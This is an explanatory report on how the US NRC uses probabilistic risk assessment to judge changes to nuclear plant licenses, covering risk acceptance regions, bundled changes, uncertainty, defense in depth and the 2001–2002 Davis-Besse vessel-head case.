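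When a result approaches or slightly exceeds a limit, the operator should also address matters that the risk figures do not cover. It should explain which accident sequences contribute most, how realistically the model treats them, how earlier changes have affected the plant's risk, whether that risk is trending up or down, and whether the change would make the plant harder to run. The NRC also wants to know about the plant's inspection findings and operating events, the benefit of the change relative to the added risk, and whether the operator could get that benefit with a smaller increase in risk. If base risk appears to be above a limit, the operator should discuss whether it is practical to reduce it.

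An operator can go further and argue that the NRC should treat a Region I change as if it were in Region II, or a Region II change as if it were in Region III. The choice of region matters most at a plant that is over a total limit. Suppose the second plant proposes a change with a ΔCDF of 1.3 × 10^-6. The application fails in Region II because of the plant's total, but the NRC can consider it in Region III.

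The operator can argue in two main ways. It can show that part of the estimate is too pessimistic, for example because the model assumes that any fire in a room destroys everything in it. Or it can point to a safety benefit that the model does not count, such as the crew having to shut the reactor down less often. It must also check for harms that the model leaves out, such as extra work for the control room crew.

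An operator may take precautions that offset the added risk, such as bringing in a temporary generator during repairs. If it relies on them to meet the guidelines, it should include them in the risk model. The calculated increase then already reflects their benefit, so the operator cannot fairly use that benefit again to argue for leniency.

### Flexibility against predictability

Blurred lines make it harder for an operator to know in advance whether an application will succeed. This is a real drawback because the NRC wrote in the 2011 revision that it intended the guide to "improve consistency in regulatory decisions". In its July 2026 draft rule, the NRC again defended numerical risk tests, partly by arguing that they would make screening more consistent and predictable.

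A sharp line would be more predictable but often arbitrary, because modeling assumptions can easily move a result across it. It would also give analysts a strong incentive to adjust those assumptions until the result fell just below 10^-6. Blurred lines weaken that incentive because a result just under the limit attracts extra scrutiny.

Discretion tends to favor the operator, however, because the NRC explains in some detail how to argue for a more lenient region, and the operator has the money and the motive to do so. The NRC's reviewers can counter this bias, and the NRC also expects operators to test alternative assumptions that would make the result worse. How well these checks work depends on how hard the reviewers challenge the operator's argument.

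The NRC does not say how far above a limit still counts as "slightly", and any stated tolerance would soon have become the new limit. Publishing the reasoning behind each decision is a better remedy because it lets later applicants see how the staff has used its discretion. The NRC acknowledges that comparing results with the guidelines is "somewhat subjective" and expects good documentation of the basis for each decision.

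All of this assumes that the NRC reviews the application. Where operators approve their own changes, the NRC treats the limits as firm, and the July 2026 draft would set them at half the Region III values for one class of changes, according to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

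### Bundling increases with decreases

An operator can put several changes into one application, which the NRC calls a combined change request, and the NRC compares their net effect with the numerical guidelines. This gives the second plant a way to reduce its pump testing. If the operator also improves a backup power supply, which lowers CDF by 5 × 10^-6, the two changes together reduce CDF by 10^-6. The application counts as a decrease in CDF, even though the NRC would have turned away the testing change on its own.

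If any change in the bundle raises risk, the operator must calculate the contribution of every change separately and address the uncertainty in each. If every change lowers risk, a qualitative argument may be enough for some or all of them.

Bundled changes should normally be related, for example by affecting the same system, safety function or group of accident sequences, or by being of the same type, such as several extensions of repair times. The NRC does not rule out unrelated changes, but it expects the operator to explain in detail how the changes relate to one another and how the model represents them, because the net figure depends on this. The operator also has to evaluate both each change and the whole bundle against the safety principles.

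A favorable net figure is not enough if the bundle moves risk around the plant in the wrong way. When a bundle includes an increase, the NRC sets these limits:

- The bundle should not raise the risk from accident sequences that are already significant.
- It should not turn a minor contributor into a significant one.
- It should not create significant new accident sequences or combinations of failures.
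- The operator should not offset more risk from relatively likely events with less risk from unlikely ones, even if both involve the same safety function.

Under the last limit, for example, the NRC would not want an operator to accept more risk from ruptured steam generator tubes in return for less risk from earthquakes. (Steam generator tubes carry hot reactor water past the separate water that turns to steam for the turbine.) A likely reason is that the risk estimate for tube ruptures is more trustworthy. It draws on a good deal of operating experience, while the estimate for severe earthquakes depends much more on modeling. The plant could therefore take on a well-supported increase in risk in return for a reduction that is doubtful.

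This caution can prevent safety improvements. Suppose an operator offers to strengthen its plant against earthquakes, cutting CDF by 2 × 10^-5, if it may relax tube inspections in a way that adds 3 × 10^-6. By these estimates, the trade removes far more risk than it adds. If the NRC refuses, the operator may have no reason to pay for the strengthening. But a rule based only on the net change would let an operator concentrate risk in one weak spot, and an error in the estimate for that spot would then matter much more. To avoid this, the NRC sets limits that also rule out some worthwhile trades. It also expects a bundle of changes to bring some safety benefit, such as simpler operations or more attention to the most important equipment.

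The changes remain linked after approval. If the second plant's operator later wants to remove the improved backup power supply, it must address whether the rest of the original bundle would still be acceptable. If not, the operator has to tell the NRC what it will do about the reduced pump testing.

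## Estimating total risk and the change in risk

An operator gets both the plant's total risk and the change in risk from one risk model. The operator runs the model for the plant as it is, changes the parts the proposal would affect, runs the model again and subtracts the first result from the second.

### From a proposed change to a number

The operator first has to identify which parts of the PRA the proposed change affects. The NRC wants a cause-and-effect link, so the operator must work out which equipment would fail more often or spend longer out of service, and which actions by plant staff would become less reliable. For example, testing a pump less often raises the chance that it fails to start, because a fault can go unnoticed for longer. If nothing in the model corresponds to the change, the operator must either extend the model or assess the effect qualitatively.

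The operator then recalculates the risk from each hazard and adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for the pump-testing proposal in the earlier example, at the plant with a CDF of 6 × 10^-5. The split between hazards is invented.

| Source of core damage | CDF now | CDF after the change | ΔCDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment faults at power | 1.50 × 10^-5 | 1.70 × 10^-5 | 2.0 × 10^-6 |
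| Internal floods | 0.50 × 10^-5 | 0.52 × 10^-5 | 0.2 × 10^-6 |
| Fires | 2.50 × 10^-5 | 2.62 × 10^-5 | 1.2 × 10^-6 |
| Earthquakes | 1.00 × 10^-5 | 1.03 × 10^-5 | 0.3 × 10^-6 |
| Accidents during shutdown | 0.50 × 10^-5 | 0.53 × 10^-5 | 0.3 × 10^-6 |
| Total | 6.00 × 10^-5 | 6.40 × 10^-5 | 4.0 × 10^-6 |

An operator that modeled only equipment faults would report half the true ΔCDF and a quarter of the true total. Here, the change would still fall in the same region. But if every increase were a third as large, the ΔCDF would be 7 × 10^-7 from equipment faults alone, in Region III, and 1.3 × 10^-6 in full, in Region II.

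The NRC considers it mathematically correct to add the estimates because the hazards and operating states are independent, but the estimates are not equally realistic. Analysts usually study fires, floods and earthquakes by screening, in which they start with pessimistic assumptions and refine only the scenarios that look important. The minor scenarios keep their pessimistic values, so the total mixes careful estimates with rough upper bounds. The NRC accepts such totals but expects the operator to know which contributions are biased, and in which direction.

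### What makes a risk model acceptable

In a companion document, Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC describes how to show that a base PRA, the model of the plant before the change, is good enough to support a decision. The current edition, the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), measures a model in four ways:

- Scope is the range of hazards and operating states that the model covers.
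- Level of detail determines whether the model can show the effect of the change at all.
- Conformance with the technical elements means that the analysts carried out each of the standard component analyses, and did so correctly.
- Plant representation is how closely the model matches the plant as built and operated, including earlier changes to it.

The detailed requirements come from a standard published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. The NRC endorses it with some exceptions. The standard groups its requirements into capability categories, according to how detailed, realistic and plant-specific the analysis is. The NRC generally expects Category II, which represents current good practice. The endorsed standard covers internal and external hazards while the reactor is at power. Standards for low power and shutdown were still in development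 in 2018.

Under a 2004 Commission policy, if a hazard missing from the risk model could change the decision and an endorsed standard exists for it, the operator should model the hazard to that standard. A qualitative argument is enough only if including the hazard would not alter the comparison with the guidelines.

Qualified analysts then conduct a peer review, checking the model against the standard and recording its strengths and weaknesses. This largely replaces a detailed NRC review of the base model, so NRC reviewers can concentrate on key assumptions and on relevant problems that the peer reviewers found. This saves a great deal of work, but it makes the agency dependent on a process that the industry developed and runs. Because peer review tests whether a model follows accepted practice, it would probably miss a mistake that most analysts share.

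The NRC asks less of a model when the case for a change rests mainly on traditional engineering analysis.

### Why a change is often easier to estimate than a total

Subtracting one result from the other removes any error that is the same in both runs. Suppose analysts overlook a flood scenario with a frequency of 2 × 10^-5. The plant's total CDF is too low by that amount, but ΔCDF is still correct if the proposal has no effect on the flood scenario. For this reason, NRC staff answering common questions in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describe ΔCDF as less sensitive than the totals to many of the uncertainties. An operator that needs only ΔCDF also has fewer modeling choices to defend, because the change usually affects only part of the model.

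However, errors in any factor that multiplies the change do not cancel. In the earlier diesel generator example, storms cut off the grid once in 50 years, and the longer repair time gave a ΔCDF of 5 × 10^-7. If storms actually cut off the grid once in 25 years, ΔCDF doubles to 10^-6, the upper edge of Region III.

Subtraction is also misleading when the change affects something outside the model. If an operator with no fire model proposed to inspect its fire barriers less often, it would calculate a ΔCDF of zero. A pessimistic assumption can also make the calculated change too low, even though it makes the total too high. If analysts assume that any fire in a room destroys both pumps there, making the pumps less reliable adds nothing to the calculated fire risk, because the model already treats them as lost.

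Common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several pieces of equipment, are especially hard to estimate. In the diesel example, the chance of losing both generators was 1 in 1,000, and independent failures accounted for only a tenth of that. If less frequent testing makes each generator a fifth more likely to fail but the common-cause part stays the same, ΔCDF is 4.4 × 10^-8. If the common-cause part also rises by a fifth, ΔCDF is 2.2 × 10^-7, five times as much. Data on simultaneous failures are sparse, so the figure the operator reports depends largely on the analyst's judgment.

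The NRC's main concern about implementing changes is that a change covering a large class of equipment might cause unexpected deterioration in many items at once. When the uncertainty is high, the agency expects the operator to introduce such a change in phases.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The NRC divides the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge into three types, and an operator has to handle each differently.

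Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in the model, such as the failure rate of a valve or the yearly frequency of grid failures. Analysts give each number a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value from every distribution, calculates CDF, and repeats the process many times to build a distribution for CDF. The operator compares the mean of that distribution with the guidelines.

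Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something. The NRC's examples include human performance, common-cause failures, and how reactor coolant pump seals behave after losing cooling. Analysts sometimes assign probabilities to competing models and include them all, as they do for earthquake frequencies. More often they choose one model, preferably a widely accepted one, and rerun the calculation with reasonable alternatives. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and it has at least as sound a basis as the original assumption. The proposal should generally stay in the same region under these alternatives. If it does not, the operator may need to add precautions or monitoring. This test is manageable, but it gives little protection when the accepted view is wrong.

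Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about risk from causes that the model leaves out. Sometimes methods exist for modeling these causes but the operator has not applied them, which is common for shutdown accidents and some external hazards. The operator can extend the model, calculate an upper bound, accept a stricter guideline or argue that the missing risk is too small to matter. For a Region III proposal, the operator can also design the change so that it does not affect the missing hazards.

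No method exists for estimating the risk from some other causes. The NRC gives the example of how an organization's performance affects safety, which analysts cannot yet calculate explicitly. The agency relies on defense in depth to cover such gaps.

Leaving out a cause of accidents always makes the estimate of total risk too low. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, discuss this bias in estimates of the risk to spacecraft crews, and warn that the known causes can be a small fraction of all causes, especially in a new system. US reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years, so the known fraction should be much higher for them, but omitted causes still bias their risk estimates low.

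### Why the guidelines use mean values

According to Siu and colleagues, the NRC staff considered testing two values from each distribution, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, while developing the guide. The staff chose the mean alone, which fitted the safety goals and gave decision-makers one number to compare with each limit. The means for each hazard can also be added to get the mean for the whole plant, whereas adding 95th percentiles generally gives a figure well above the plant's 95th percentile.

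The mean also has the advantage of rising with uncertainty, which gives operators some incentive to reduce that uncertainty. Siu and colleagues give the example of a CDF with a 5th percentile of 10^-6 and a 95th percentile of 10^-4. The median is 10^-5, but the high values pull the mean up to 2.7 × 10^-5. If better data narrowed the range to a factor of three on either side of the same median, the mean would fall to about 1.25 × 10^-5.

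Analysts usually include only parameter uncertainties in the calculation. Even so, in most of the full-scope studies from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the 95th percentile for CDF was close to or more than ten times the 5th percentile.

### A worked example with two pumps

Analysts can also get the mean wrong by overlooking a connection between parameters. Suppose a plant would need two identical standby pumps 0.2 times a year because of a proposed change, and the core would be damaged if both failed. The chance that a pump fails when needed is uncertain, so analysts describe it with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of high values. Its mean is 10^-3 and its error factor is 10, meaning the 95th percentile is ten times the median.

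The obvious calculation multiplies the means:

0.2 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 2 × 10^-7 per year

This puts the change in Region III, but the calculation is wrong. The pumps are of the same type, and the analysts estimated both failure probabilities from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for the other.

For example, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that pumps of this type fail one time in 100, and otherwise they never fail. The mean failure probability is 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the means for two pumps gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. The true probability is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times higher.

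This effect is called the state-of-knowledge correlation. It differs from common-cause failure because it does not require a physical connection between the pumps. The pumps can fail independently at their true rate, but any error in the analysts' estimate of that rate applies to both.

Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, give a formula for the correction. For n components with the same lognormal distribution, the product of the means must be multiplied by e^(n(n−1)σ²/2), where σ is the natural logarithm of the error factor divided by 1.645. For the two pumps:

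- σ = 2.303 / 1.645 = 1.40, so σ² = 1.96
- the correction is e^1.96, or about 7.1
- ΔCDF = 7.1 × 2 × 10^-7 = 1.4 × 10^-6 per year

The proposal is now in Region II, so the plant's total CDF matters.

The correction depends heavily on the error factor. With an error factor of 5, it would be 2.6 and ΔCDF would be 5 × 10^-7, still in Region III. With more than two components, the shape of the distribution also matters. For three pumps with an error factor of 10, the correction is about 360 for a lognormal distribution and 94 for a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance.

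PRA software handles the correlation by drawing one value in each run and using it for every component that shares the data. The NRC lets operators skip this step if they can show that the correlation does not matter to the decision, for example because few of the important accident sequences involve several failures with a shared parameter.

### How the totals compare with real accidents

Siu and colleagues collected operators' estimates of total CDF for 61 US reactors. The estimates ranged from about 4 × 10^-6 to 10^-4, with an average of 5 × 10^-5. Estimates of total LERF for 55 reactors ranged from 8 × 10^-8 to 3 × 10^-5, so the highest was about three times the limit on total LERF.

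US light-water reactors have had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in what was then about 3,840 reactor-years of operation. That is a rate of roughly 3 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, about five times the average estimate. The underlying rate is highly uncertain with only one accident, and Siu and colleagues put its 5th and 95th percentiles at 10^-5 and 8 × 10^-4. If the true average had been 5 × 10^-5 throughout, the chance of at least one accident would have been about 17 percent. This record is therefore compatible with the models but does not confirm them.

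The worldwide record suggests a higher rate. One count includes six damaged power reactors in 15,400 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima, and Fermi 1, a US reactor cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. This gives a rate of 4 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, with a range of 2 × 10^-4 to 7 × 10^-4. At a rate of 5 × 10^-5, the expected number of such accidents would be less than one. Counting Fukushima as a single event still leaves four, which is hard to attribute to chance.

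Siu and colleagues object that the world rate lumps together reactors with different designs, sites and regulators, and ignores improvements made after accidents. That is a good reason not to use it for a particular US plant, but it does not fully vindicate the models. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to re-examine their standard practices.

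Analysts have had to add major causes of accidents to their risk estimates before. They developed detailed fire models after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Around 1990, a French study found that CDF during low power and shutdown could be comparable to CDF at full power under some conditions, which led the NRC to commission its own studies. Siu and colleagues say that fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds can contribute significantly to CDF, but do not break down their totals by hazard. A total that covers only equipment faults at power is therefore a poor guide to whether a plant meets the limit.

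The NRC is attempting a much fuller calculation in its Level 3 PRA project, which extends the analysis from core damage through radioactive releases to harm to the public. It set out to cover all hazards and operating states at one site, including accidents that involve more than one reactor or other radioactive material there. The models describe the plant as it was in 2012, but the NRC did not publish its drafts on shutdown accidents for comment until June 2025. The NRC also changed some of the plant's information to fit its own assumptions and methods, and says it will not use the reports as the sole basis for any regulatory decision about the plant. The project is more useful for finding what ordinary models miss than for checking an operator's figures.

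### The Union of Concerned Scientists' criticism

The best-known criticism of these models came two years after the NRC issued the guide. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2000), the nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the models described plants that did not exist. Analysts assumed that plants met all their safety requirements, although operators reported more than a thousand violations a year. Analysts also assumed that plant designs were sound, although the NRC had counted 3,540 reported design errors between 1985 and 1994. The models generally left out aging and gave too little weight to human error.

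Lochbaum's most telling evidence was that similar plants had very different results. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri were built from the same blueprints, but their operators estimated that a flood in the same electrical room was ten times more likely to damage the core at Callaway, and a small pipe break 20 times more likely to do so. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the operator first calculated an accident risk 13 times that of its sister plant, Sequoyah, and then revised it to twice Sequoyah's. Lochbaum blamed the lack of any minimum standard for the models. Operators did not use the same definition of core damage.

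Later that year, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* that Lochbaum had counted violations and design errors without considering whether they mattered for safety. A study had found that about 8 percent of design problems had some safety significance in 1990, and only 1 percent in 1998. The committee denied that analysts ignored human error, but agreed that it was among the larger sources of uncertainty. It also noted that the NRC does not base its decisions on the risk figures alone.

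Lochbaum had also complained that the models treated reactor vessels as unbreakable. The committee answered that the frequency of vessel failure was well below 5 × 10^-6 per reactor-year, which it called negligible. Calling it negligible is reasonable when compared with a total limit of 10^-4. But 5 × 10^-6 is five times the limit for a very small increase, so an operator could not neglect vessel failure when estimating the effect of a change that affected the vessel.

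The committee argued that sister plants, though supposedly identical, often differ in equipment and procedures. Its example was St. Lucie in Florida, so it did not explain the gap between Wolf Creek and Callaway. It conceded that results depended partly on the team doing the analysis, and that the industry needed standards. It also agreed that many models were limited in scope, that the studies Lochbaum used were out of date, and that the public should have better access to the newer ones. The committee wrote, "Are there deficient PRAs out there? Yes," but doubted that operators would be allowed to use them in licensing decisions.

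The standard and the peer reviews that the NRC now relies on address much of this criticism. They give analysts common definitions and methods, which should reduce arbitrary differences between teams. They help less with accident causes that no team knows how to model.

### Operators' estimates against the NRC's

The NRC has its own model of each plant, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model, so it can compare its own risk estimate with the operator's. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2017) used such pairs of estimates to examine whether the models had improved. For ten serious safety violations since 2000, the operators' estimates of the added risk were on average 12.7 percent of the NRC's, and the closest was half the NRC's figure. For the ten most significant events of 1969 to 1979, the industry's average had been 11.8 percent, so he concluded that the gap had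 barely narrowed.

The older average is misleading because it includes the Three Mile Island accident, to which both the industry and the NRC assigned a 100 percent chance of core damage, since the damage had already happened. For the other nine events, the industry's estimates averaged about 2 percent of the NRC's. By this measure, agreement improved roughly sixfold, although a large gap remained.

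The ten later cases also exaggerate the usual disagreement. Lochbaum chose them from violations that the NRC had rated as serious, which favors cases where the agency's estimate was high, and an operator facing a penalty has an incentive to argue for a low one. Still, these were estimates of a change in risk, which is supposed to be easier to calculate than total risk. An operator applying for a license amendment also benefits from a low estimate. An eightfold difference could put the same proposal at 8 × 10^-7 in one model and above 6 × 10^-6 in the other.

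The NRC and the industry have worked to bring their models closer together. The Idaho National Laboratory describes joint work on the technical issues that most affect total CDF in both sets of models. In 2011, the NRC found a limited number of cases in which its models and the operators' apparently differed on how much equipment was enough to prevent core damage. The agency also compares its models with the operators' and updates its own using information that operators supply voluntarily (Zoulis, 2021, *PRA Counterpart Meeting*). This keeps the NRC's models true to the plants but makes agreement between the two sets only partly independent evidence that either is right.

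The NRC's SPAR models have also had gaps. In 2015 all of them covered equipment faults at power, but the NRC was still developing the parts for fires, earthquakes and high winds. In 2016 its staff considered alternatives to the SPAR models, including using the operators' models, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017). That might have saved money and avoided disputes over whose figure was right, but the agency would have lost its own estimate to compare with the operator's. The NRC was still updating the SPAR models in 2021.

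## Tests beyond the numbers, and the Davis-Besse decision

Because risk models leave out some causes of accidents, the NRC requires that the other four principles be met even when the estimated risk is low: compliance with regulations, defense in depth, safety margins and monitoring. In late 2001 its staff applied all five principles to Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor with suspected cracks, and allowed it to keep running for several more weeks. The plant turned out to be in much worse condition than the staff had assumed.

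### Compliance, margins and monitoring

Compliance is the simplest of the four tests. A small ΔCDF does not justify breaching a regulation, so an operator that wants relief from a rule must request an exemption.

Safety margins are the difference between what equipment can withstand and what it must withstand. A risk model usually treats a component as either working or failed, so a change can reduce that margin without affecting CDF. Suppose a pipe can take twice its highest expected pressure, and a change reduces that to 1.2 times. The model may still treat the pipe as sound, but an error in the pressure calculation that was harmless before could now result in a burst pipe.

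Monitoring begins after the NRC approves a change. The operator cannot observe ΔCDF directly, but it can check the assumptions behind the estimate. If it tests its pumps less often on the assumption that they will fail to start one time in 200, several failures in the first 50 tests would show that the assumption was wrong. The NRC expects the operator to record and correct such problems.

### Seven considerations for defense in depth

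The NRC describes defense in depth as four layers of protection at a nuclear plant. The plant's design should make upsets rare, its safety systems should prevent core damage when an upset happens, and its containment should hold the radioactive material if the core is damaged. The fourth layer protects people from a release through measures such as remote siting and evacuation.

In 2011 and 2016, the Commission told the staff to describe defense in depth more precisely so that everyone would apply it the same way. The 2011 instruction came in a decision about emergency pumps that rely on the raised pressure inside the containment during an accident. If the containment leaks, those pumps may stop working properly, so the plant could lose two layers of protection at once.

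The 2018 revision explains in detail how to test a proposed change against seven considerations, which concern the plant as a whole, its equipment and its people.

| Area | Consideration | What the operator should show |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plant | Balance among the layers | No layer becomes significantly less effective |
| Whole plant | Design criteria | The plant still meets the intent of the criteria in its licensing basis |
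| Equipment | Redundancy, independence and diversity | Important systems still have enough backups, which are separate from one another and work in different ways |
| Equipment | Common-cause failure | The change creates no new way for one cause to disable several components, and weakens no existing defense |
| Equipment | Physical barriers | The fuel's metal cladding, the reactor cooling system and the containment all remain effective and do not become more dependent on one another |
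| People | Reliance on programs | Inspections, training and manual actions do not take over too much of the work of equipment |
| People | Human error | The change creates no important new task that staff may perform unreliably, and makes existing errors no more than slightly likelier |

The operator has to address all seven, even if only to explain briefly why the change does not affect one of them.

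The NRC wants these tests because "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms" appear neither in risk models nor in traditional engineering analyses. A backup pump that works on a different principle can help protect against a cause of failure that nobody has listed. For the same reason, the NRC lets an operator use risk results to support its case, but not as the only basis for it. The NRC is less strict about redundancy. The operator mainly has to show that any loss of redundancy does not significantly increase risk, which again depends on the risk model.

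The wording also leaves a lot to judgment. Most of the tests depend on whether an effect is "significant", and the NRC gives no threshold. Under the NRC's wording, a change passes if it has no significant impact on any single consideration "or" no significant impact on all seven collectively. Read literally, this would let a change do serious harm under one consideration and still pass because its overall effect was modest. Elsewhere the NRC expects the operator to meet the intent of every consideration, which is the safer reading. If the test is borrowed for another rule, it would be better to replace "or" with "and".

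### A change that passes on risk and fails on defense in depth

Suppose a plant has automatic controls that start the emergency cooling pumps after a certain kind of pipe break. The controls are old and expensive to maintain, so the operator proposes to remove them and have the control room crew start the pumps by hand. The figures are invented. The break happens once in 20,000 years, the controls fail one time in 1,000, and the crew would fail one time in 100. If the pumps do not start, the core is damaged.

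The CDF from this sequence would rise from 5 × 10^-8 to 5 × 10^-7 per reactor-year, a ΔCDF of 4.5 × 10^-7, which is in Region III. If one in twenty of the added accidents led to a large early release, ΔLERF would be about 2 × 10^-8, also in Region III.

The proposal would still probably fail. The NRC says that reliance on a program may be excessive when the program replaces an engineered means of performing a safety function, as it would here. The proposal would also give the crew a new task to perform quickly in an emergency.

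If analysts can quantify their doubts about the crew, they can use a more pessimistic number instead of a separate test. For example, if the crew failed one time in 10, ΔCDF would be about 5 × 10^-6, and the NRC could decide on that basis. But a more pessimistic number does not help if the crew's instruments mislead them in a way that nobody has thought of. With the separate test, the NRC will sometimes refuse a change that would have done no harm.

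### Cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse had a steel lid, or vessel head, that was 18 feet across and six inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, passed through it and housed the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The fullest account of what happened there is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

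The NRC had known for years that the nozzles could crack, but it was not very worried because the known cracks ran lengthwise. In spring 2001, however, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around the nozzles. Such a crack could make a nozzle snap off, and the pressure inside the vessel would then eject it and let cooling water escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until a refueling shutdown due to start on March 31, 2002.

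There was good reason to think Davis-Besse was already leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy had not recently examined all its nozzles. The plant's technical specifications prohibited any leak through the walls of the reactor cooling system, but FirstEnergy could look for one only by shutting down. According to GAO, the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown for violating the specifications. The staff instead drafted an order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist.

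The staff had no specific guidance for an order like this, so they used Regulatory Guide 1.174. They reasoned that the Oconee cracks were a special circumstance, because a known hazard now looked much more likely and the required inspections could miss it. In mid-September they concluded that running past December without an inspection would satisfy the first principle, compliance, but not the other four.

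The draft order went to the Commission on November 21. About a week later, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16. It also offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit to slow the cracking, and to name a person to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", since a small drop in temperature for seven weeks would barely affect the cracks. The staff gave weight to the extra person, who they thought would have no other duties. They learned after the decision that FirstEnergy had planned to add the task to someone's regular job.

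On November 28, Brian Sheron, the key NRC decision-maker in the case, asked the staff whether they could accept the February date, and three objected. Sheron then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until February, and nobody did. The NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer and dropped the order.

### Which risk estimate the staff used

The staff needed to know how often a nozzle would break off and how likely core damage would be if one did. They took the probability of core damage from FirstEnergy. For the break frequency, they started from FirstEnergy's analysis but gave no credit for an earlier inspection that might have caught the cracking, which raised the frequency to 3.4 × 10^-2 per year. An NRC analyst then lowered it to 2 × 10^-2 per year as a "best estimate".

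| | FirstEnergy | NRC staff |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a nozzle breaking off, per year | 2.58 × 10^-3 | 2 × 10^-2 |
| Chance of core damage if it does | 2.7 × 10^-3 | 2.7 × 10^-3 |
| Added CDF, per reactor-year | 7 × 10^-6 | 5.4 × 10^-5 |
| Added chance of core damage over seven weeks (0.13 year) | 9 × 10^-7 | 7 × 10^-6, which the staff rounded to 5 × 10^-6 |

GAO compared the CDF increase of 5.4 × 10^-5 with the guidelines. The increase is more than five times the larger limit on changes in CDF, which puts it well into Region I. Estimates of the plant's base CDF ranged from 4 × 10^-5 to 6.6 × 10^-5, so the cracks roughly doubled the plant's CDF.

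In its reply to a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) said that the correct figure was 5 × 10^-6. This would be in Region II, and the plant's base CDF was below the total limit. The agency explained that the larger figure was an intermediate step that described a full year of operation, which nobody had proposed. Without the final multiplication, seven weeks of operation would count the same as a year. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, called this use of a yearly average "at best unusual" and inconsistent with the guide.

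The NRC was right that the length of exposure matters, and risk models similarly spread a diesel generator's repair days over the year. But a yearly average does not limit a plant's risk while a problem lasts. A plant could run for three and a half days with an added CDF of 10^-3 per year and stay below 10^-5 for the year. The NRC's companion guide on repair times therefore sets a separate limit of 5 × 10^-7 on the added chance of core damage. The Davis-Besse figure was ten times that limit. The NRC answered that the limit applied only to equipment outages and was meant to prevent very high risks lasting a few hours.

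The estimate was too rough for such a close comparison. Before rounding, it was 7 × 10^-6, so an error of 50 percent would have taken it past 10^-5 even by the NRC's method. The staff had done no uncertainty analysis. They told the consultants that their results were accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3" but gave no basis for this. The consultants interviewed about a dozen people and heard several different accounts of where the frequency of nozzle failure had come from. FirstEnergy's analysis had also left out four nozzles at the center of the head, on the assumption that they could not develop the dangerous kind of crack. When workers inspected the head, they found that three central nozzles had cracked through, and one of those also had a crack running around it.

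### The cavity in the vessel head

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February 2002. In March, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid deposits from the head and found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Operators dissolve boric acid in the reactor's cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. The acid had leaked through the cracked nozzles and corroded the steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

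The staff's risk estimate had not included corrosion. They thought that water leaking onto the hot head would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. But the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* says that the industry and the agency had considered extensive corrosion of a vessel head from nozzle leaks in 1993. They judged it unlikely because they expected someone to detect the leak first. Later tests had shown that boric acid dripping onto hot steel could eat away about four inches a year.

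The leak was not detected as expected, although there were plenty of signs. Before mid-1998, unexplained leakage from the cooling system was about 0.06 gallons per minute or less. Even after repairs in 1999, it was 0.15 to 0.25. The NRC did not pursue the increase because the limit was 1 gallon per minute. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak at the corroded nozzle at 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of that limit. Between late 1998 and May 2001, the company had to clean boric acid from the containment air coolers 28 times, and rust particles collected in the radiation monitor filters. The NRC continued to rate Davis-Besse a good performer.

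Later estimates of the risk were higher. In February 2003, an NRC regional office raised the estimated frequency of a nozzle breaking off to 3 × 10^-2 per year. Assuming the same chance of core damage as before, that gives an added CDF of about 8 × 10^-5, which still leaves out corrosion. In May 2004, the NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. The NRC's program for analyzing accident precursors later estimated the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 × 10^-3, roughly a hundred times the staff's full-year figure. That result also reflects faults in emergency cooling equipment discovered during the shutdown.

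The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC fined the company more than $5 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, and FirstEnergy paid another $28 million under a settlement.

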